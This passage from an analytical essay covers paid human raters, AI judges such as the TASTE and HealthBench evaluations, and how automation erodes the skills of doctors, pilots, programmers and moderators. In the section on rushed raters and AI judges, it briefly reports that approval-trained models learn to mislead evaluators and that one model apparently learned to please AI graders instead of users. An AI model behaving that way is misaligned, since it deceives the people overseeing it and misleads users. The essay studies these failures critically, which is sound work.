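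The leading labs publish little about whom they pay for judgement, so the best evidence comes from their research papers. For the projects in these papers, the labs pay for small amounts of expert time and try to reuse the experts' work. For *HealthBench* (2025), a test of how well chatbots answer health questions, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI had 262 physicians write 48,562 scoring criteria, which a model then applies to each new answer. Anthropic's TASTE project, described below, paid ten safety researchers at professional rates. Neither project shows how the labs buy everyday ratings, which they buy in far larger numbers.

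### What hurry does to a rating

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on rushed evaluators. They trained models on human approval, using questions about a long text and programming problems, and gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After the training, people approved wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs.

The AI researcher Micah Carroll and colleagues later reviewed the code behind those figures and argued that bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. They still accepted that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, as the GPT-4o episode had shown.

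In a less famous experiment in the same paper, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model only when its answers were right or its programs passed every test. The model became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the model had not been trained to explain itself better, and evaluators who found its explanations unconvincing often marked themselves unsure. So people who are short of time may not rate a more accurate model any higher.

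Neither experiment varied the time limit, so they cannot show how much of this is due to hurry. Google's contractors could measure this. For example, when the limit at GlobalLogic fell from 30 minutes to 15, the company could have had new raters score a few hundred already-rated answers under the shorter limit, then asked experts to decide which rating was right where the two differed.

### When the rater asks a chatbot

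A rater who has 15 minutes to deal with a question on an unfamiliar subject, and isn't allowed to skip it, may be tempted to paste it into a chatbot.

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. They recorded keystrokes and trained a classifier to recognise machine-written text, and estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

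A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated chatbot use at about 30% when the instructions didn't mention chatbots. Asking workers not to use them and disabling copy and paste cut this by about half. Summaries written with a chatbot were good but resembled one another. Workers who were asked not to use one wrote summaries that contained less of the essential information.

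An employer that bans chatbots can therefore make the work worse in the short run. These studies are from 2023 and concern writing, which is more tedious than choosing between two answers, so they don't show how many raters use chatbots now. Models have improved a lot since then, so the temptation to use them must be stronger.

A chatbot's help may not matter for a summary, but it defeats the purpose of a rating, because the company wanted a person's judgment of a machine's answer and gets another machine's output instead. If the two machines are similar, the second will tend to approve the first one's mistakes. Meta has the same problem when one model checks another's removals.

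Measuring how often raters agree, the usual way of checking their work, would not reveal that some are copying a chatbot. Suppose raters judge whether answers are right, and each is correct 80% of the time. Two raters working independently would agree on 68% of answers (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If 40% of raters instead copied the verdicts of one chatbot that is also correct 80% of the time, both raters would be copying in 16% of pairs, and those pairs would always agree. Overall agreement would rise to about 73%. A manager who tracks agreement would think the raters had improved, although their labels would be no more accurate. If every rater copied the chatbot, they would always agree, but 20% of the labels would still be wrong.

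### How an AI judge works

A company that suspects its raters of getting their answers from a chatbot may decide to use the chatbot as the judge instead. It can then at least see what the chatbot is doing.

People first write the standard, which can be a short list of principles, such as "prefer the answer that admits what it doesn't know", or a detailed scoring guide for one question. The AI judge then receives the standard, the question and either one answer to score or two to compare. Careful developers show it each pair in both orders and average the results, because many models tend to favour the answer in a particular position. The scores can measure a finished model or, like a reward model's scores, train a new one. People also label a random sample and compare their labels with the judge's. If the two differ too often, they rewrite the standard or change the judge.

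Training against an AI judge has the same weakness as training against human raters, because the model learns what pleases the judge. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this has happened to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he wrote that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. He based this on his impression from using the model rather than on measurements.

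AI judges have matched people on everyday questions for years. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbots' answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. In *HealthBench*, OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed among themselves. Medicine is a difficult subject, but the physicians had already done the hard part by writing down what a good answer must contain.

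### TASTE, a test without an answer key

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI judges can decide which of two AI safety research proposals is better, a much less settled question. Nobody can look up the answer, so the paper uses experienced researchers' opinions as the standard.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from one to five and recorded how confident they were. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig's team then counted how often one researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not been part of that discussion. Guessing would produce a match 50% of the time.

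| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion raised agreement among the judgements that researchers felt sure of, which were fewer than a fifth of the total, but not overall. On the remaining judgements, the experts agreed no more often than chance would predict. The test therefore uses only pairs for which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs, on which other researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time.

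Time pressure may explain some of this. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals individually, or six minutes per proposal, less time than the hurried Gemini rater had for 500 words. Transcripts of the discussions show that 17% of disagreements arose because somebody had misread the proposal and 9% because somebody did not know about earlier work. But 23% reflected different expectations of what would work and 21% different views of what mattered, and more time would not necessarily have resolved those.

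The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing on 92 pairs usually scores between 40% and 60%, so this result is barely distinguishable from luck. None of the other 18 models did better than chance, and the lowest score, about 41%, is also within the range for guessing.

One of the models' faults looks easy to fix. The researchers told judges in their scoring guide not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs.

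The small number of pairs is a bigger problem for anyone comparing models. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a larger test by reconstructing 1,099 machine-learning proposals from papers submitted to a conference. A model's score on it has a margin of error of about three points, compared with ten for TASTE. Its labels are the soundness scores that peer reviewers gave the papers, so it too relies on human work that the developers of AI judges don't pay for.

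TASTE also measures agreement with the ten researchers rather than correctness, so a poor score does not prove that a model's research judgement is poor. A model that was a better judge of research than they were would lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

### Are AI judges better than tired raters?

Defenders of AI judges say that the models cost less, apply the same standard all day and often judge better than a tired person. This is a strong argument when the alternative is the raters at GlobalLogic. A good model in 2026 very probably judges an answer about chemotherapy better than a technical writer who has 15 minutes, and it would be odd to defend the technical writer's rating as human oversight. Companies choosing between hurried generalists and a model should usually choose the model.

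The case for AI judges is weaker for difficult judgements. Fable 5 reached 60% on TASTE only at its highest effort setting, and scored 48% at its lowest. Developers who choose AI judges to save money will be tempted to use low effort settings, which rush the judges much as time limits rush human raters. AI judgements can also be inconsistent. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, models' stated probabilities moved by up to 25 points.

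The *TASTE* comparison may also favour the people, who could talk and revise their scores while the models could not. A reader on the forum LessWrong, where the team also posted *TASTE*, doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

### What people still have to do

People have to write the scoring guide and revise it when it rewards the wrong thing. In TASTE, comparison with human labels revealed that the models focused too heavily on the question. Without those labels, the models' scores would have looked reasonable.

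They also have to label a sample, and the audit is only meaningful if they do this well. As with Amazon's shop bills, the sample should be random and include the easy cases. They should not see the judge's verdict first, since people short of time tend to accept it. They need to know the subject, be able to say when they don't, and have enough time to work without a chatbot. Two of them should label some of the same items separately to measure how often experts agree. A judge that matches experts 60% of the time is doing badly if the experts match each other 77% of the time, but about as well as anyone can if they match each other 53% of the time.

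TASTE took about 90 hours of scoring and discussion, roughly one hour for every pair that passed the filters. Measuring a judge's agreement to within five percentage points takes nearly 400 pairs, or about ten weeks of one expert's time, for a single subject. A large lab can easily pay for that once, but repeating it as models change every few months is harder, particularly if the company moved to AI judges to stop paying people.

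Even a good audit of this kind would show only that the judge's ratings match the experts'. Testing whether the experts' judgment is good would require carrying out a few of the proposals that they rejected and the models rated highly.

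## Colonoscopy and flying: what happens to skills under automation

Doctors and airline pilots are not hidden workers, but researchers have tested how well they work with and without automation. Companies have seldom done this, at least in public, for moderators or remote assistants. The results for doctors and pilots help in judging what may happen to those workers as software takes over more of their routine decisions.

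### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why skills might suffer in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper about industrial plants and flight decks. The argument goes like this:

1. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks that they could not work out how to automate.
2. Those tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
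3. Taking over requires practised hands and a good knowledge of the process. Both fade without use, and the knowledge develops only through use and feedback.
4. Someone who has not been running the process also lacks an up-to-date picture of it. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one.
5. If the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than usual.

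The operator therefore needs more skill than before but has less. Bainbridge thought that the operators of the time were "riding on their skills" from years of manual control, and that nobody could expect later generations to have those skills. Monitoring is also hard, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. The plant therefore needs an alarm, and somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

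The argument does not apply everywhere. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and pointed out that operators who handle alarms all day get plenty of practice. The third step is also a claim about people, so it needs to be tested with measurements.

### Polish doctors after AI arrived

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

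Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The clinics then used it on some days but not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

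| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall is therefore unlikely to be pure chance, but it could be small or very large. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

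A bigger worry than chance is that nobody randomised the comparison between the two periods, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men. The researchers adjusted for that, but they did not know why more than a third of all the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Busier doctors may also have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took.

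The last column of the table raises a further doubt, because even with AI on, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived, although that difference could be chance. By contrast, randomised trials of such software have found an average gain of about 8 points. Rushed examinations, or patients with fewer adenomas, would lower the rate both with and without AI. So would a loss of skill, because a doctor using AI still has to inspect the colon. The study cannot separate these explanations.

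*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists other published objections, including that the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. I would not give this much weight, since that number fell by a fifth, about the same proportion as the detection rate, and the study was too small to be sure the fall was real. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall at all. That is more reassuring, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall of a fifth.

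If the loss of skill is real, many trials also exaggerate how much the software helps. In these trials, the same doctors work with AI on some patients and without it on others, so any skill they lose by using AI makes their results without it worse.

### A Norwegian trial finds no loss

The closest thing to a replication is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before, during and after their use of AI. The trial measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

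| | Before AI | With AI | After giving it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse afterwards. The experienced group's odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A small loss is possible, but a loss as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely.

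Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether, which would make it more like a lapse of attention than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused without it. The experienced Norwegians also got no benefit from the software, so they had probably not come to depend on it.

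The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. For the less experienced doctors, the last phase came on average 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial's measure also ignored polyps under 5 mm, so it would miss a decline in spotting them. Pedersen and colleagues describe another study, by Okumura and others, in which detection without AI held up over three years, but learning could have hidden a loss there too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The medical evidence therefore gives reason for concern but does not settle whether automation erodes skills.

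### What pilots forget

In aviation, some skills last much better than others under automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation.

The 16 pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, though only two said they ever practised with all the automation off. They made a few more speed and altitude errors than the autopilot did. They did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying by hand. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one got through the whole exercise without a significant error.

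| Task without the flight computer | Pilots who got it wrong |
|---|---|
| Tune in a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Find the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the right heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |

The pilots could still work the equipment, so they had not forgotten the procedures. But they lost track of where they were and what came next, things the flight computer normally tracks for them.

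The researchers also introduced faults and secretly disabled the warning system. When one altimeter went wrong, all 16 pilots remarked on it, but five did not check it against the others, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off, and for half of the pilots it went off at least four times.

These numbers are alarming, but they don't show that the pilots' skills declined, because nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier. They may always have made such mistakes. Their copilot had also been told not to volunteer advice, which a real copilot would do. A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe provides some of the missing evidence. Its pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. They kept their hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and their ability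 to keep track of the flight declined significantly.

Attention may matter as well as practice. About every two minutes, Casner's team asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Perhaps pilots who stop following the computer's work lose the ability to do it themselves, though weaker navigators might also let their minds wander more.

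### Learning with an assistant

The doctors and pilots had learned their jobs before the machines arrived. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested people who were still learning. They gave 52 programmers 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

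The group with AI scored about 4 points lower out of 27 and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging (finding out why code fails), the skill people most need when checking AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think the gap arose because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have asked better questions. The experiment lasted about an hour and tested people immediately. It used GPT-4o, an old model by now. Today's coding agents leave the programmer even less to do, and Shen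 and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with them.

Other studies partly support this. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, and how much of the reasoning they had still done themselves mattered most. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) mentions a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students whose homework marks rose and closed-book exam marks fell after they started using AI, but it also mentions an experiment that found no later loss. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and found that signs of AI use were associated with slower progress, except among those who had made it onto teams for the elite contests.

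### Skills that fade and skills that nobody builds

Deskilling can happen in two ways. A trained person can lose a skill because a machine now does the task and they stop practising it, or an employer can redesign the job so that newcomers never acquire the skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026) uses the word only for the first, which it describes as easier to reverse, at least in principle, because the employer can bring back the practice. The first is also easier to detect, since the same person's scores go down.

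The other kind of skill loss, in which newcomers never learn to work without AI, does not show up in individual scores because newcomers have no earlier score to compare with. The presence of experienced colleagues also masks it for years. Suppose a team loses 10% of its members each year and replaces them with people who learned the job with AI and cannot do it alone. After five years, 59% of the team could still work without AI, and after ten years 35%, even if none of the original members had forgotten anything.

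Skills can also suffer for reasons other than AI. When GlobalLogic halved its raters' time limit, new raters had less chance to get good at checking facts. Learning with AI does not always harm skills, either. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with AI performed better colonoscopies, although the study covered only six doctors.

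### Remote assistants and moderators

Skill fading is probably a minor problem for Waymo's remote assistants on common questions. Someone who answers questions about blocked lanes all day fits the exception Bainbridge allowed for operators with frequent alarms. Fading is a bigger risk with rare questions. If an agent handles 100 requests a shift and one in 5,000 concerns a school bus with its signals on, the agent will see one about every ten weeks. Waymo's six-monthly retraining and separate tests for each type of request are sensible precautions against fading.

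The fourth step of Bainbridge's argument worries me more. A plant operator took at least a quarter of an hour to build a picture of the process, while a remote assistant answers in seconds about a street scene they haven't been watching. The assistant can't learn from practice what happened before the question arrived. If Waymo's screens don't already replay the last few seconds, adding a replay would probably help more than extra lectures.

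Moderators who see only the hard cases also get enough practice, because they judge posts all day. Their problem is feedback, which Bainbridge thought essential to building knowledge. They learn whether the quality analyst agrees with them, but only occasionally find out whether a post did any harm.

The greater risk is to new moderators. Easy posts teach a beginner how the rules work, and when software takes those away, the beginner starts with hard cases such as satire and coded threats. If the screen also shows the software's verdict, the beginner can accept it without working anything out, like the programmers who let the assistant write everything. Nobody has published a test of this, but Meta could run one with scores its contractors already collect, by comparing recruits who started on a full mix of posts with recruits who started on what the software left over.

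### Why a company might let skills go

A sensible company may decide not to maintain these skills. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff work alongside an automatic checker. In the model, a better checker reduces the value of extra human skill while the checker is running, so the organisation pays for less practice.

| In Gan and Gan's illustration | Errors caught while the checker works | Errors caught when it first fails |
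|---|---|---|
| Least informative checker | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Most informative checker | 99.3% | 21.5% |

These numbers come from a model, not a real workplace. In the model, the organisation with the best checker would catch more errors overall, even if it never rebuilt its skills, unless the checker was out of action more than about 19% of the time. For most businesses that is a good trade-off, but not if the errors during a failure are much worse than ordinary errors or all come at once, as the stalled cars did in San Francisco.

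Promising to retrain people when the checker fails does not solve the problem, because training takes time. In another of Gan and Gan's examples, new training takes four periods to have an effect and staff lose 10% of their skill each period, so the organisation has to start with 37% more skill than it needs.

### Which remedies work

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying practice predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total experience did. Some regulators require recent practice. A US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep a licence active, and must take a yearly operating test. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

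But people have to practise the skill that fades. None of Casner's 16 pilots ever practised navigating by radio beacon alone, and three landings do little to maintain that skill. Regulators also have to know whether the practice happens. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but in 2016 government auditors found that the regulator was not well equipped to tell how often they did. Train operators on the Washington Metro had 15 years of enforced practice at driving by hand after the 2009 crash, and now do so mainly when conditions are difficult.

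The Polish study gives reason to doubt this remedy, because its doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, far more practice than any of these rules would require. If their detection rate fell because they lost skill, regular practice did not protect them. If it fell because they had got used to AI's help, they needed something to keep them alert, and practice alone may not do that.

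Simulators can present emergencies that are too rare or too dangerous to practise for real. According to a review that Gan and Gan cite, simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific medical skills. Among the 16 pilots in Casner's study, however, the seven who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training repeats a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had warned that nobody can simulate unknown faults, and advised teaching general strategies instead. For a remote assistant, that would mean practising on scenes that fit none of the usual request types.

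Another remedy is to plant test items with known answers in the ordinary work queue. This suits moderators, raters and remote assistants better than it suits pilots, because their work already arrives as separate items. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% would show up reliably with about 200 test items before and 200 after. A team of 20 moderators could complete each set by judging ten items apiece, but a single moderator would need about 17 shifts to judge 200 if 2% of the posts in a queue like Sama's were tests.

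Gan and Gan recommend tests of this sort, which would also show whether staff were merely agreeing with the machine. However, they have only proposed a study of how skills change over time. Bainbridge warned against planting false machine failures to keep people alert, because people then stop trusting the machine. Sending an idle agent a recorded scene of a school bus, without passing the answer to any car, avoids this problem. Waymo would have to stop sending such scenes during a surge, and workers who already distrust their managers, as Sama's did, may see the tests as another way to cut their bonus.

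The evidence for rotating people between tasks is the thinnest. Bainbridge cites a preliminary study in which operators with more varied work felt a greater sense of achievement, but this is not evidence about their skill. Rotation can also spread practice too thinly. If Waymo's roughly 300 full-time agents shared, say, 600 school-bus questions a month, each would get two. If 30 specialists handled them all, each would get 20, and about seven specialists would be on duty at any time. Specialists look better for rare, dangerous questions, provided seven are enough on the busiest morning. For moderators, the best form of rotation seems to be a regular spell of judging a random sample of posts without seeing the software's verdict. This would give them easy posts to learn from and give the company an unbiased check on the software.

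Designers can also change the assistant itself. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback on how people were using an AI assistant led them to leave fewer answers to it. It was harder to get them to do better afterwards than people who had never had AI.

### What EU law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of AI systems classed as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how those people should keep their competence when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify it. A hospital might comply by training its doctors once. The US rules for reactor operators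 are much more specific, requiring quarterly shifts and a yearly test.

Neither duty applies yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reported that an amending regulation postponed the deadline for the Act's eight listed high-risk areas by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the human oversight duties unchanged. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the whole Act takes effect. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. Content moderation is not one of the eight areas, so the new deadline will make little difference to the people who check Meta's software.
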